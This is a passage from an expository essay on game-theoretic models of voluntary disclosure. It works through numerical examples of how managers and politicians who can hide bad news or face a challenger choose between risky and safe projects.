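The agent can therefore lose up to a fraction 1 − R of the distance between the first best and the worst possible outcome. Suppose R is 0.75 and the first best is 100. The guaranteed payoff is 75 if outcomes cannot fall below 0, 50 if they can fall to −100, and −175 if they can fall to −1,000. The possible loss is unlimited if there is no limit to how bad outcomes can be.

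For example, an agent might choose between a project that pays 0 for certain and a gamble that gains 98,020 with probability 1/100 and otherwise loses 1,980, for an average loss of 980. These are the payoffs from the earlier long-shot example, multiplied by 1,000 and then reduced by 1,980, so an agent with α = 0 and q1 = 1/100 still takes the gamble in equilibrium. The observer assumes that a silent agent has lost about 990. An agent who secretly took the safe project would face the same assumption 99 times in 100, because it could prove its result only 1 time in 100. If the gamble's gains and losses are multiplied by ten, the average loss rises to 9,800, and the agent still takes the gamble over a certain 0.

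Whether the guarantee is reassuring depends on how bad the worst outcome is. A shareholder can lose no more than the value of the shares, but for a policy that could severely harm the public, the worst outcome may be so bad that the guarantee offers little reassurance.

### When caring more about the outcome lowers the payoff

R rises with α, so the worst case improves as the agent cares more about the true outcome. But R covers all possible sets of projects. For one particular set, Ben-Porath and colleagues show that a larger α can reduce the agent's payoff in an equilibrium where it randomizes. Two of the three projects in their example are enough to see why:

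- Project A pays 964 or 532 with equal odds, so its mean is 748.
- Project B pays about 843 with probability 7/8 and otherwise nothing, so its mean is 738.

If q1 is 1/2, then for any α between 1/9 and 1/3 there is an equilibrium in which the agent randomizes between A and B. At α = 0.2, the agent chooses A 60% of the time and has an expected payoff of 744. At α = 0.3, the agent chooses A 15% of the time and has an expected payoff of 739.5.

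An agent with a larger α has more reason to choose A, which has the higher mean. It will keep randomizing only if the silence belief is lower, which makes A less attractive because A's outcome falls below the silence belief half the time and B's only one time in eight. The silence belief is lower only if the observer thinks the agent is less likely to have chosen A. In equilibrium the observer is right, so the agent chooses A less often.

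The effect here is less than 1% of the payoff. It also depends on which equilibrium the agent and observer are in, because there are two others at these values of α, one in which the agent always chooses A and one in which it always chooses B. Above α = 1/3, only the equilibrium in which the agent always chooses A remains.

There are several equilibria because pessimism about the project can be self-fulfilling. If the observer expects the agent to choose B, the silence belief is low, which makes B the better choice for the agent.

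### A manager who also decides how much to invest

Theorem 2 gives the worst case over all sets of projects. Working out how the loss changes with market pressure and access to information in a specific setting requires a narrower model, such as Guttman and Meng's three-stage model, in which the manager also decides how much to invest.

1. The manager secretly chooses a safe or a risky project. Each has a productivity, x, that is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range around the same average, K. The risky project has the wider range.
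2. With probability q1, the manager learns x and can disclose it or stay silent. The market then sets the share price equal to the cash flow it expects.
3. The manager invests an amount I, which the market does not see. The project produces a cash flow of 2√(xI) − I.

The manager's payoff is

α · (cash flow) + (1 − α) · (share price)

so 1 − α measures the pressure to please the stock market.

By the last decision, the share price is already set, so the manager invests whatever amount maximizes cash flow. A manager who knows x invests x, and the cash flow is also x. A manager who does not know x has to choose one amount for all possible values. The best choice is the square of the average of √x, which is also the expected cash flow.

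For a project whose productivity ranges from 0 to 200, the uninformed manager invests about 88.9. If productivity turns out to be 50, this is too much, and the cash flow is 44.4 instead of 50. If productivity is 200, it is too little, and the cash flow is 177.8 instead of 200. Guttman and Meng call the average loss from such errors, here 11.1, the "cost of ignorance". It equals the variance of the square root of productivity and is larger for the risky project.

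The manager weighs this extra cost against the risky project's higher option value, and prefers the risky project when

(1 − α)q1 · (extra option value) > α(1 − q1) · (extra cost of ignorance)

### Why there is only one equilibrium

If investors become more confident that the manager has taken the risky project, the price of a silent firm falls, both because the manager is more likely to be hiding bad news and because an uninformed manager will invest less effectively. The lower price reduces the option value of both projects, but the risky one loses more. The manager's preference for the risky project therefore weakens as investors come to expect that choice.

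The manager's preference for the risky project falls steadily as the market comes to expect it, so the market's expectation can match the manager's choice at only one point. At that point, the manager always takes the safe project, always takes the risky one, or randomizes between them with particular odds. With projects A and B, by contrast, the worse project becomes more attractive when the market expects it.

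As noted in the previous section, more market pressure never makes the manager less likely to choose the risky project. In this model, then, a manager who cares more about the true outcome is never worse off.

Better access to information never makes a manager less likely to choose the risky project. An informed manager avoids the disadvantage of ignorance and can hide bad news, and both benefits are greater for the risky project. Better access also makes silence more suspicious, which makes hiding less valuable, but Guttman and Meng prove that this opposing effect is always weaker.

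In the choice between F and G with α = 0, by contrast, better access to evidence eventually made the gamble, F, less likely. The means of F and G differ by 1 at every level of access, so when the option value of silence falls, nothing offsets the loss to F. In Guttman and Meng's model, the difference in expected cash flow shrinks as access improves, which keeps the risky project attractive.

### Why the loss rises and then falls

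Compared with a manager who has to disclose everything, and who therefore always takes the safe project, the expected loss of cash flow is

(probability of the risky project) · (1 − q1) · (extra cost of ignorance)

As q1 rises, the first factor rises or stays the same, while the second falls. To see the result, let the safe project have a productivity of exactly 100 and let the risky one range from 0 to 200. The extra cost of ignorance is then 11.1. For a manager who cares equally about cash flow and the share price (α = 0.5), the model gives these values:

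| Access to information (q1) | Price of a silent firm | Probability of the risky project | Expected loss of cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 90.9 | 0.41 | 3.0 |
| 0.40 | 81.6 | 0.83 | 5.5 |
| 0.42 | 78.3 | 0.97 | 6.3 |
| 0.50 | 74.9 | 1 | 5.6 |
| 0.75 | 61.0 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 0.90 | 44.4 | 1 | 1.1 |

Up to a q1 of about 0.31, the manager chooses the safe project, because with the risky one it would too often have to invest without knowing how much to put in. Between 0.31 and 0.42, the manager chooses the risky project with rising probability, and the loss grows quickly. The loss peaks at about 6.4, just above q1 = 0.42, where the manager starts to choose the risky project every time. Beyond that point, more access cannot make the choice worse and only makes the manager more likely to know how much to invest, so the loss shrinks.

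Market pressure affects both how large the loss gets and where it peaks. At α = 0.2, the manager takes the risky project once q1 exceeds 0.1, and the loss peaks at about 9.7. At α = 0.8, the manager avoids the risky project until q1 reaches 0.64, and the loss never exceeds about 1.4. A manager who cares only about the share price takes the risky project at every level of access, so more information always reduces the loss.

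For α strictly between 0 and 1, a company can have lower expected cash flow because its manager is better informed. In the example, expected cash flow is 100 when q1 is 0.25 and about 94 when q1 is 0.42. This happens only if the two projects differ enough in risk. If their risks are similar, Guttman and Meng find that expected cash flow always rises with access, because the benefit of investing the right amount outweighs the harm from choosing the riskier project.

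The losses in this model are small compared with those Theorem 2 allows. Even with the riskiest project, an uninformed manager loses only a ninth of its average productivity, so the choice of project can never waste more than that. The worst cases in Theorem 2 come from long shots that almost always return nothing, whereas Guttman and Meng's projects have outcomes spread evenly around the average. A real firm's potential loss therefore depends heavily on whether its options include such long shots.

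A manager who can secretly pay for a better chance of learning x will also spend too much on information, because a manager who learns bad news can hide it among those who learned nothing and can't prove it.

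## What changes when an opponent can also disclose

An incumbent politician who advertises a policy's successes before an election usually faces a rival who is looking for its failures. Similar contests occur within firms. In an example from Ben-Porath and colleagues, one division leads a prestigious project, and senior management will give it to another division if the work seems to be going badly. The second division may know something about the project's progress and would like management to see the bad parts.

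The full model includes an opponent, the challenger, who obtains proof of the outcome with probability q2 and wants the observer's belief to be as low as possible. The agent and the challenger decide separately what to show, and neither knows whether the other has evidence. A challenger may also care about the true outcome, as a rival politician might, but this makes no difference because the challenger cannot affect the outcome.

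A challenger with proof of x shows it if x is below the silence belief x̂ and hides it if x is above. So for any outcome other than x̂, one of the two parties wants the observer to know it. Gentzkow and Kamenica credit Milgrom and Roberts (1986) with observing that this condition can lead to full revelation. It does not here, because the party who wants to show the outcome may have no proof. In *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, Shin (1994) studied a similar problem, in which an arbitrator hears a plaintiff and a defendant without knowing how well informed either is.

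### When only the challenger has evidence

Suppose first that the agent never has evidence (q1 = 0). If the challenger has none either, the observer believes x̂. If the challenger has proof of x, the belief is the smaller of x and x̂. The agent's expected payoff from a project with mean μ is therefore

αμ + (1 − α)[(1 − q2)x̂ + q2 · E[min(x, x̂)]]

Outcomes above x̂ do nothing for the agent's reputation, while outcomes below it can do harm. Since min(x, x̂) = x̂ − max(x̂ − x, 0), the payoff is also

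αμ + (1 − α)x̂ − (1 − α)q2 · E[max(x̂ − x, 0)]

The last term contains the expected shortfall below x̂. This shortfall was the option value of silence when the agent controlled the evidence, and it counted in a project's favor. It now counts against the project, so the agent acts as if risk-averse.

Silence is now good news, because the challenger may be hiding a success. After silence, the believed value of the project is its mean plus q2 times the expected shortfall.

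Project F from the earlier examples pays 0 or 6 with equal odds. If the alternative is a certain 2, F is now the first best, with a mean of 3. If α = 0 and the observer expects the certain 2, an agent who secretly switched to F would sometimes have a failure exposed and would never get credit for a success, so its expected payoff would fall from 2 to 2 − q2. The agent therefore stays with the safe project and loses a third of the first-best payoff. This is the only equilibrium if q2 is below 1/2. If q2 is 1/2 or more, choosing F is also an equilibrium, because an observer who expects F then takes silence as a strong enough sign of success.

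Ben-Porath and colleagues' result on excessive risk reverses when only the challenger can have evidence (Theorem 3). If the agent cares at least partly about the observer's belief, and all projects have the same lowest and highest possible outcomes, the agent never chooses a project that is strongly riskier than another. The two projects have equal means, so their payoffs differ only in the shortfall term, and the riskier project has the larger shortfall.

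### Why caution can cost almost everything

In Theorem 4, Ben-Porath and colleagues show that the agent keeps at least this share of the first best:

α / [α + (1 − α)q2]

A short argument gives the same limit. Let x* be the outcome of the first-best project and μ* its mean. The agent must prefer the project it chooses, so

αμ + (1 − α)q2 · E[min(x, x̂)] ≥ αμ* + (1 − α)q2 · E[min(x*, x̂)]

Outcomes are never negative, so the last term is at least zero. The average of min(x, x̂) on the left is at most μ. So [α + (1 − α)q2] · μ ≥ αμ*, which rearranges to the formula.

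To see how the agent can come close to this limit, let α = 0.1 and q2 = 0.5, and suppose that the observer expects a project that pays 1 for certain. The agent could switch to a long shot that pays 540 one time in a hundred and otherwise nothing, for an average of 5.4. But the challenger would expose every failure it had proof of, and would hide the rare success. Switching would give the agent about 0.995, so it keeps the certain 1, which is less than a fifth of the first best. (The formula's limit is 18%.)

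As α approaches zero, so does the guaranteed share. The challenger hides any outcome above x̂, so a project that turns out better than the observer expects benefits the agent only through the true outcome, which an agent with α = 0 doesn't care about. An agent with evidence of its own could show the better result, so it always kept at least half when it had no challenger.

A better-informed challenger also makes the worst case steadily worse. With α = 0.25, the guaranteed share is 77% at q2 = 0.1, 50% at q2 = 1/3 and 27% at q2 = 0.9. When the agent had no challenger, frequent access to evidence did little harm because silence became so suspicious.

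### A challenger who always has evidence

When q2 = 1, the observer knows that the challenger has proof, so a silent challenger must be hiding something good. One might expect this unraveling to solve the problem.

Ben-Porath and colleagues give an example in which this fails. The agent cares only about the observer's belief and chooses between a certain payoff of 1 and an even chance of 0 or 100. Suppose the observer expects the agent to choose the certain payoff. If the challenger shows nothing, the observer concludes that the outcome was 1, the only outcome the safe project can produce. If the agent secretly took the gamble, the challenger would reveal a 0 but stay silent about a 100, and the observer would then still believe the outcome was 1. The gamble would therefore give the agent 1/2 on average, so the agent keeps the safe project, which is worth a fiftieth of the first best. The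 agent would still choose the safe project if its certain payoff were smaller but positive.

Unraveling works when the agent chooses the project the observer expects. The observer takes silence as a sign of the best outcome that project can produce, which is correct if the project always yields 1. But an unexpected project may do better than anything the observer has considered. Nobody will then correct the observer's underestimate, because the agent has no proof and the challenger doesn't want to show any.

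An agent that cares somewhat about the true outcome can still choose badly. With α = 0.1, it would take a certain 10 over the gamble, which is worth 50 on average.

The efficient choice is also an equilibrium. If the observer expects the gamble, it reads silence as 100 and the agent gets 50 on average. If the agent switched to the certain 1, the opponent would always reveal the 1. Either project can therefore be chosen in equilibrium, depending on what the observer expects. When q2 = 1, the efficient choice is an equilibrium for any set of projects. If the observer expects a first-best project, it takes silence to mean that project's best outcome. If the agent chose another project, the observer's belief would on average be no higher than that project's mean, which is no higher than the first-best mean.

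If all projects have the same set of possible outcomes, only the efficient equilibria remain at q2 = 1. Silence then means the highest outcome that any project can produce, so the agent simply maximizes the mean. (Among projects with equal means it is indifferent, so Theorem 3 needs q2 to be below 1, a condition missing from the published statement.)

This exception can disappear if there is even a small chance that the challenger has no evidence. Suppose the safe project has a one-in-a-million chance of paying 0, a one-in-a-million chance of paying 100, and otherwise pays 1. If the challenger always has evidence, silence means the project paid 100. If the challenger has evidence 99% of the time, silence almost always means it had none, and the expected payoff given silence is only about 1.01. The agent can then be stuck with the safe project again.

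### When both sides may have evidence

With both parties in the game, the observer learns of an outcome above x̂ with probability q1, because only the agent wants to show it. It learns of an outcome below x̂ with probability q2, because only the challenger does. The observer's average belief is therefore

x̂ + q1 · E[max(x − x̂, 0)] − q2 · E[max(x̂ − x, 0)]

The expected excess above x̂ equals μ − x̂ plus the expected shortfall below it. After this substitution, the agent's payoff is

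[α + (1 − α)q1] · μ + (1 − α)(q1 − q2) · E[max(x̂ − x, 0)] + (1 − α)(1 − q1)x̂

This is the payoff of an agent without a challenger, except that the option value of silence is multiplied by q1 − q2 instead of q1. The equation for the silence belief changes in the same way:

(1 − q1)(μ − x̂) = (q1 − q2) · E[max(x̂ − x, 0)]

If the agent has better access than the challenger, it still likes risk, but less than before. If the challenger has better access, the coefficient is negative and the agent is too cautious.

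Ben-Porath and colleagues make this an exact equivalence in their Theorem 5. When q1 is at least q2, the equilibria are the same as in a game without a challenger, where the agent's weight on the true outcome is α + (1 − α)q2 and its access to evidence is (q1 − q2)/(1 − q2). When q2 is at least q1, they match those of a game where only the challenger can have evidence, the agent's weight is α + (1 − α)q1, and the challenger's access is (q2 − q1)/(1 − q1). One can check both cases by matching the coefficients in the payoff.

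For example, let α = 0, q1 = 0.6 and q2 = 0.2. In the equivalent game without a challenger, the agent's weight on the true outcome is 0.2 and its access is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The agent therefore gets at least (0.2 + 0.4)/(0.2 + 0.6) = 75% of the first best under the one-sided bound. The table keeps α and q1 at these values and varies the challenger's access, q2.

| Challenger's access (q2) | Weight on the true outcome in the equivalent game | Who has evidence in the equivalent game | Guaranteed share |
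|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Agent, 0.6 | 71% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | Agent, 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | Agent, 1/3 | 82% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | Nobody | 100% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | Challenger, 0.5 | 75% |
| 1 | 0.6 | Challenger, 1 | 60% |

When q1 = q2, the option value drops out of the payoff, and the agent chooses the first best unless α and both levels of access are zero. Good and bad outcomes then reach the observer with the same probability, as they did when an independent auditor published the results, so the observer's belief after silence equals the project's mean.

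The agent can gain from having an opponent. In the choice between F and a certain 4, an agent with α = 0 and q1 = 0.6 and no challenger gambles on F 80% of the time, and its expected payoff is 3.2. A challenger with q2 = 0.2 reduces the gambling to 40% and raises the payoff to 3.6. If q2 is at least 0.3, the agent can always choose the certain 4 in equilibrium. For this pair of projects, the challenger needs only half the agent's access to make that possible.

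Only the overall probabilities q1 and q2 enter the payoff, so it does not matter whether the two parties tend to get evidence at the same time. One leaked report might reach both or neither, or each might have its own sources. Either way, a failure comes out exactly when the challenger has proof of it, because the agent would not reveal it even with proof.

### Whether equal access is enough

For elections, Ben-Porath and colleagues suggest that equal access for the incumbent and the challenger may be the best available remedy, and that a free press can help maintain it. This means aiming for balance rather than the best-informed opposition possible, since in the table a challenger with perfect access leaves the agent with a worse guarantee than no challenger. But equal values of q1 and q2 work only under fairly demanding conditions.

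The challenger has to want the observer to see every bad outcome, but a rival who voted for the policy may prefer to keep quiet about its failures. Allies of the agent also upset the balance between good and bad news. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) shows that two parties on the same side who may hold the same evidence act like one party who has it whenever either of them does. Suppose an incumbent, an ally and a rival each have an independent 30% chance of having proof. Good news then comes out 51% of the time and bad news 30% of the time, so the incumbent still has a reason to gamble.

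Each side's evidence must also reveal the whole outcome. Suppose only the incumbent can prove a policy's benefits and only the rival can prove its costs, each with probability 0.5, and the benefits and costs are independent. The two probabilities are equal, but each part of the outcome is a separate game in which only one side can disclose, so the incumbent will take too much risk with the benefits and too little with the costs.

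Disclosure must be free, or at least no harder for one side than for the other. If publishing a failure exposes the challenger to a lawsuit, some failures will stay hidden even if both sides have equal access. Even equal costs can do harm. In one example from Kartik and colleagues, a decision maker estimates whether a claim is true. Each party obtains its own evidence with probability 0.8 and pays a cost of 0.36 to disclose it. A party acting alone discloses both kinds of evidence that favor it. When an opponent joins, each party discloses only the more favorable kind, and the decision maker's average squared error rises slightly, from 0.1864 to 0.19. Each party has less reason to pay to disclose the less favorable kind because it expects the other's evidence to correct part of the error that withholding causes. No agent chooses a project in this example, so it shows a loss of accuracy, not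 a worse decision by an agent.

Even without costs, Kartik and colleagues find that two opponents who may hold the same evidence each disclose less than they would alone, so some decision makers would prefer to hear from only one of them. As far as I can tell from the algebra, this preference arises only when the opponents have unequal access to the evidence. In the example of the firm whose value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, an agent with q1 = 0.9 and no challenger discloses every value above 0.24 that it can prove. With a challenger at q2 = 0.5, the agent discloses only those above 0.31. Values between 0.24 and 0.31 are then disclosed only by the challenger, 50% of the time instead of 90%. When access is equal, the challenger discloses the values the agent stops disclosing, as often as the agent would have alone.

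One side's access to evidence may also depend on the other's. The model treats q1 and q2 as fixed, but politicians and firms have to spend time and money on finding evidence. In the model of *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017), experts invest in information that they can later conceal. When one expert acquires more, the others acquire less, even if they are on opposite sides. Helping a challenger to investigate could therefore lower the agent's access as well as raise the challenger's, and overshoot the point of balance. Court procedure can also weaken the incentive to gather evidence. In the model of *Adversarial disclosure with cross examination*, a party who can cross-examine its opponent without suitable safeguards has less reason to gather its own evidence, because it can attack the other side's case instead.

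Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, are a real-world example of challengers. *Short-Sale Constraints and Corporate Investment* examines rule changes outside the United States and finds that firms cut capital spending and grew more slowly when short selling expanded. This fits the prediction of caution but is only weak evidence, since a firm can invest less without choosing safer projects, and share prices fell at the same time. Research on a US experiment that relaxed short-selling rules also calls for care. In *The SEC's Short-Sale Experiment*, Black, Desai and colleagues (2024) reassessed the indirect effects reported in earlier studies and found that choices of sample and statistical specification can produce significant results without any underlying economic mechanism.

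## Choosing projects for the evidence they produce

So far, we have assumed that every project is equally likely to produce evidence, but real projects often differ. One drug trial may report within a year and another only after five. A manager who needs a higher share price in two years can hope to publish results only from the first.

Ben-Porath and colleagues allow for this in a variation on their model without a challenger. Each project now has its own probability of evidence, q. An agent who takes a project with mean μ expects

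αμ + (1 − α)x̂ + (1 − α)q · E[max(x − x̂, 0)]

As before, the middle term is the same for every project. The last term covers cases where the agent has proof of an outcome better than the silence belief, and so can raise the observer's belief from x̂ to x. When q was the same for all projects, the agent compared their means and the failures it could hide. Now that q varies, the agent also compares how often each project would let it show a success.

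### Two projects with the same outcomes

Suppose two projects each pay 0 or 6 with equal odds, but one yields evidence half the time and the other a quarter of the time. The agent cares only about the observer's belief (α = 0). If the observer expects the project that yields evidence less often, the observer's belief after silence is about 2.57 and the agent's expected payoff is 3. The agent could raise its expected payoff to about 3.43 by secretly switching to the other project, because it would have a 6 to show twice as often.

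Ben-Porath and colleagues generalize this in Theorem 6. If two projects have the same uncertain outcomes with the same probabilities, an agent with α below 1 never chooses the one less likely to yield evidence.

To see why, suppose the agent sometimes chose the less provable project. The payoffs of the two projects differ only in the last term, where q is smaller for the less provable one. The agent could be willing to choose it only if the expected excess over x̂ were zero, which means that x̂ is at least as high as the project's best outcome. The agent would then have nothing worth showing, so the observer's belief would always be x̂. The true outcome would be lower on average, so the agent's payoff would be below x̂. But the agent's equilibrium payoff is never below x̂, because it equals the observer's average belief and the agent hides anything that would lower that belief.

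The outcomes have to be uncertain because the agent gains nothing by proving a result that the observer already takes for granted. The published theorem also covers α = 0, where the agent cares only about the observer's belief, but the last step of the proof can fail in that case. If a third project is good enough to keep the observer's belief after silence above anything the first two could produce, the agent has no reason to prefer one project to another.

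Choosing the more provable of two equally good projects doesn't lower the expected payoff, but the agent will also accept a lower mean to get more evidence. If α = 0 and every project either succeeds and yields 6 or fails and yields 0, the agent picks the project with the highest probability of a *provable success*, which is q times the chance of success. In the example, the less provable project gives the agent a success to show 12.5% of the time. The more provable one does so more often if it succeeds more than 25% of the time. If it succeeds 26% of the time, the agent chooses it whatever the observer expects, and the expected payoff is 1.56 instead of 3.

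Concern for the true outcome limits this sacrifice. With α = 0.3, always choosing the more provable project is an equilibrium only if that project succeeds at least about 38% of the time.

### How much the agent can lose

When all projects are equally provable, even an agent with α = 0 achieves at least half of the first best, provided it sometimes has evidence. This guarantee fails when projects differ in provability. If one project yields evidence a hundred times as often as another, an agent with α = 0 will choose the first even if it succeeds only slightly more than a hundredth as often as the second.

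Ben-Porath and colleagues show in Theorem 7 that the agent always keeps at least a share α of the first best, and in some cases no more than that. The lower bound holds because the agent could switch to the first-best project. Outcomes are never negative, so at worst the observer would believe the outcome is 0, and the agent would still get α times the project's mean from the true outcome.

For the second part, let α = 0.3 and consider two projects:

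- The unprovable project yields 10 for certain, but the agent never obtains proof of this.
- The provable project yields 6 or 0 with equal odds, and the agent always obtains proof.

If the observer expects the provable project, it knows that the agent has proof and would show an outcome of 6, so it takes silence to mean 0. The agent's expected payoff is then the project's mean, 3. An agent who secretly switched to the unprovable project would have a true outcome of 10 but nothing to show, so the observer would believe the outcome was 0. The agent's payoff would be 0.3 · 10 + 0.7 · 0 = 3. Because the agent gains nothing by switching, choosing the provable project is an equilibrium. In it, the agent gets 30% of the first best. If every project had been equally provable, the agent would have gotten at least 77% of the first best.

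The payoffs depend on what the observer expects:

| Project the observer expects | Silence belief | Payoff from the unprovable project | Payoff from the provable project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provable (6 or 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Unprovable (10) | 10 | 10 | 7.9 |

The second row shows that choosing the unprovable project is also an equilibrium. An observer who expects that choice assumes that silence means 10, so the agent has no use for proof of a 6. The loss in this example therefore depends on what the observer expects. It is also fragile, because the agent in the first row is exactly indifferent between the projects. If the certain payoff were 9.8 instead of 10, the agent would strictly prefer the provable project when the observer expected it, even if proof were unavailable one time in a hundred.

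A loss of nearly the same size can occur when there is only one equilibrium. Replace the provable project with a long shot that pays 310 one time in a hundred and otherwise nothing, for an average of 3.1. Suppose the observer expects the certain 10, so that the silence belief is also 10. By switching to the long shot, the agent would get

0.3 · 3.1 + 0.7 · (0.01 · 310 + 0.99 · 10) = 10.03

This is slightly more than 10, so the agent switches. A lower silence belief makes the long shot even more attractive by comparison, so the agent always takes it and keeps 31% of the first best.

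The guarantee in Theorem 7 is the same as the one for an agent who has no evidence and faces a challenger who always has it. In both cases, the observer may give the agent no credit for choosing a better project than expected.

Better evidence about the riskier project can't solve this problem. In the earlier choice between a certain 4 and a gamble on 0 or 6, an agent with α = 0 and a 90% chance of evidence gambled only 20% of the time, because observers had become so suspicious of silence. If the agent can never prove the certain 4, the safe choice always leads to silence, so this suspicion hurts it even more than the gamble. The agent then gambles every time, as long as there is any chance of evidence about the gamble.

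### Why the benchmark needs some silence

Ben-Porath and colleagues show that an agent without control over disclosure still chooses the first best rather than favoring provable projects, even though its choice affects how often the observer learns the outcome. Suppose an auditor publishes each project's outcome with that project's own probability q, whether the news is good or bad. On average, publication moves the observer's belief from x̂ to the project's mean, which helps a project whose mean is above x̂ and hurts one whose mean is below it.

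The silence belief is now an average of the means of the projects the agent might have taken. If the agent sometimes took a project with a mean below x̂ and sometimes one with a mean above x̂, it would do better by always taking the one with the higher mean. So all the projects it takes must have the same mean, x̂. If some other project had a higher mean, the agent could switch to it and raise the true outcome without lowering the observer's average belief.

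This proof assumes that silence sometimes occurs in equilibrium. In the example with the certain 10, suppose the observer expects the provable project and the auditor always publishes its result. Silence then never occurs, so requiring beliefs to be correct in equilibrium does not determine how the observer would interpret it. If the observer would take silence to mean 0, the agent has no reason to switch to the certain 10, and the provable project, though worse, remains an equilibrium choice despite the auditor.

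That would be a strange belief, because only the unprovable project can lead to silence, and it yields 10. The observer also couldn't hold it if the auditor occasionally missed a result, say 1% of the time. The provable project would then sometimes lead to silence, and an observer who expected that project would have to estimate 3, its mean, after silence. The agent would therefore switch to the certain 10, which would give it 0.3 · 10 + 0.7 · 3 = 5.1.

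When the agent controls disclosure, by contrast, the observer can reasonably take silence to mean 0. An agent with proof of a 0 loses nothing by hiding it, so silence can occur half the time, and the observer interprets it correctly.

### When the agent can make a project more provable

The bias depends on the agent being unable to change how provable each project is. In the example, an agent who could get proof of the certain 10 for free would do so and take that project, whatever the observer expected. Ben-Porath and colleagues note that if access to evidence is free, the agent will always choose to have it, whether or not the observer can see this choice. The agent then gets the first-best outcome. The analysis is harder if access is costly and the observer can't see how much the agent has bought, especially if a challenger is also buying evidence.

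Guttman and Meng's investment model covers one such case, in which the manager can secretly pay for a better chance of learning how productive the chosen project is. The manager buys more information about the risky project than about the safe one, because being informed is worth more when the project is risky. The riskier project may therefore also be the more provable one.

### Investing in order to have something to disclose

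Wen (2013), in *Voluntary Disclosure and Investment*, studied a firm that can disclose information about an investment's cash flow only if it makes the investment. As Guttman and Meng describe the model, that cash flow is correlated with the firm's ongoing activities, so good news about the investment is also good news about the rest of the firm. The firm may therefore make an unprofitable investment so that it can disclose the result.

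The following numbers, which are not Wen's, show how strong this incentive can be. A firm owns a technology that is equally likely to work well, making it worth 120, or not, making it worth 20. The manager doesn't know which is true, but can secretly fund a pilot project that uses the same technology. The pilot earns 1 if the technology works well and loses 5 if it does not. With the pilot, the firm is worth 121 or 15, which lowers its average value from 70 to 68.

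Suppose investors expect no pilot and value a silent firm at 70. A manager who runs the pilot can prove a good result and raise the price to 121. After a bad result the manager can stay silent, and the price remains 70. The average price is then 95.5. Even a manager with a weight of 0.9 on the true value would run the pilot, since

0.9 · 68 + 0.1 · 95.5 = 70.75

Investors who understand this will expect the pilot and take silence to mean that it went badly, so they value a silent firm at 15. A manager who skipped the pilot would be in the same position as one hiding a failure, and would expect only 0.9 · 70 + 0.1 · 15 = 64.5. So the manager runs the pilot every time, and the firm is worth 68 on average instead of 70. If investors could see whether the manager had run the pilot, the manager would skip it.

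In this illustration, investing is a provable project with a lower mean than the unprovable alternative, not investing. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe Wen's effect as very different from the incentives they study. Their main model leaves it out because every project in that model yields evidence with the same probability, but their variation with unequal access comes much closer to it.

Forcing firms to disclose does not always help. *Valuing Voluntary Disclosure using a Real Options Approach* (Delaney and Thijssen, 2011) reports Wen's finding that the effect of compulsory disclosure on efficiency depends on what information firms must disclose and on the economic environment.

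A firm must invest before it has a return to disclose, and this can also change *when* it invests. In *The Impact of Voluntary Disclosure on a Firm's Investment Policy* (Delaney and Thijssen, 2015), a manager whose pay depends on the share price waits for signals about how the market would react to news of an investment's return. Each signal is right with a fixed probability of more than one half, and the manager invests once a favorable reaction seems likely enough.

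Compared with a manager who maximizes profit, this manager invests too early if good news is expected to move the share price a lot relative to bad news, and too late in the opposite case. If the expected gain from good news is large enough and the signals are not very informative, the manager may even invest when the investment is expected to lose money.

Delaney and Thijssen assume that investors who can't see whether the firm has invested infer nothing from its silence. This keeps the timing problem manageable, but it removes the suspicion that the results of Ben-Porath and colleagues depend on. In the pilot example, once investors expect a pilot, a manager who skips it loses the chance of good news, and investors also mistake the firm for one whose pilot failed. Under Delaney and Thijssen's assumption, the manager would lose only the chance of good news.

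As real-world support, Delaney and Thijssen cite a survey of more than 400 executives, about 55% of whom said they would delay a new project to meet an earnings target, even if that sacrificed a little value. This suggests that managers change real investments to make their results look better. But firms have to report their earnings, so the survey is not direct evidence that the freedom to disclose distorts the choice.

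### Why the agent favors the harder task

Many projects have several parts, and an agent may be able to prove the result of one part while hiding the result of another. Ben-Porath and colleagues study projects with two tasks. Each task counts as 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so the total outcome is 0, 1 or 2. The agent obtains proof of each task's result with probability q1, whether or not that task succeeded and independently of the other task.

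Suppose a government is responsible for the economy and for foreign affairs, where success is harder to achieve. It can choose between two plans:

- The economic plan succeeds with probability 0.9 on the economy and 0.1 in foreign affairs.
- The mixed plan succeeds with probability 0.7 on the economy and 0.3 in foreign affairs.

Both plans produce one success on average. If an auditor published each result with a fixed probability, the government would be indifferent between the two plans. But if the government controls disclosure and q1 is 1/2, it always chooses the mixed plan.

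The reason lies in how voters interpret silence on each task. The government shows every success it can prove and hides every failure. If voters expect a task to succeed with probability s, their belief after silence is

s(1 − q1) / (1 − q1 · s)

For voters who expect the mixed plan, this gives the following values:

| | Economy | Foreign affairs |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 0.7 | 0.3 |
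| Belief after silence | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Gain from showing a success | 0.46 | 0.82 |

Voters judge silence more harshly on foreign affairs than on the economy. Success on the economy was likely anyway, so a government that says nothing about it may well have succeeded without being able to prove it. Silence on foreign affairs hides a failure 41% of the time, compared with 23% for the economy. The government therefore gains more from being able to show a success in foreign affairs.

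If the government secretly switched to the economic plan, it would gain 0.2 in the probability of success on the economy and lose 0.2 in foreign affairs. It has proof half the time, so voters' average belief about the total would fall by

0.5 · 0.2 · (0.82 − 0.46) ≈ 0.036

The mixed plan is therefore an equilibrium, but the economic plan is not. If voters expected the economic plan, their belief would be 0.82 after silence on the economy and 0.05 after silence on foreign affairs, so switching to the mixed plan would raise their average belief from 1 to about 1.08.

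Ben-Porath and colleagues call this effect "hitting for the fences", a baseball term for trying to hit a home run. Their Theorem 8 compares two projects that have the same expected number of successes, where one task is harder than the other under both projects. In every equilibrium in which the agent shows all the successes it can prove and no failures, an agent with α below 1 chooses the project with the better chance on the harder task, even if that task almost never succeeds under either project.

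The agent will accept a worse project here too. With α = 0, the government in the example always chooses the mixed plan even if the plan's chance of success in foreign affairs falls from 0.3 to about 0.21. The mixed plan then produces 0.91 successes on average, 9% fewer than the economic plan.

### When neither task is always harder

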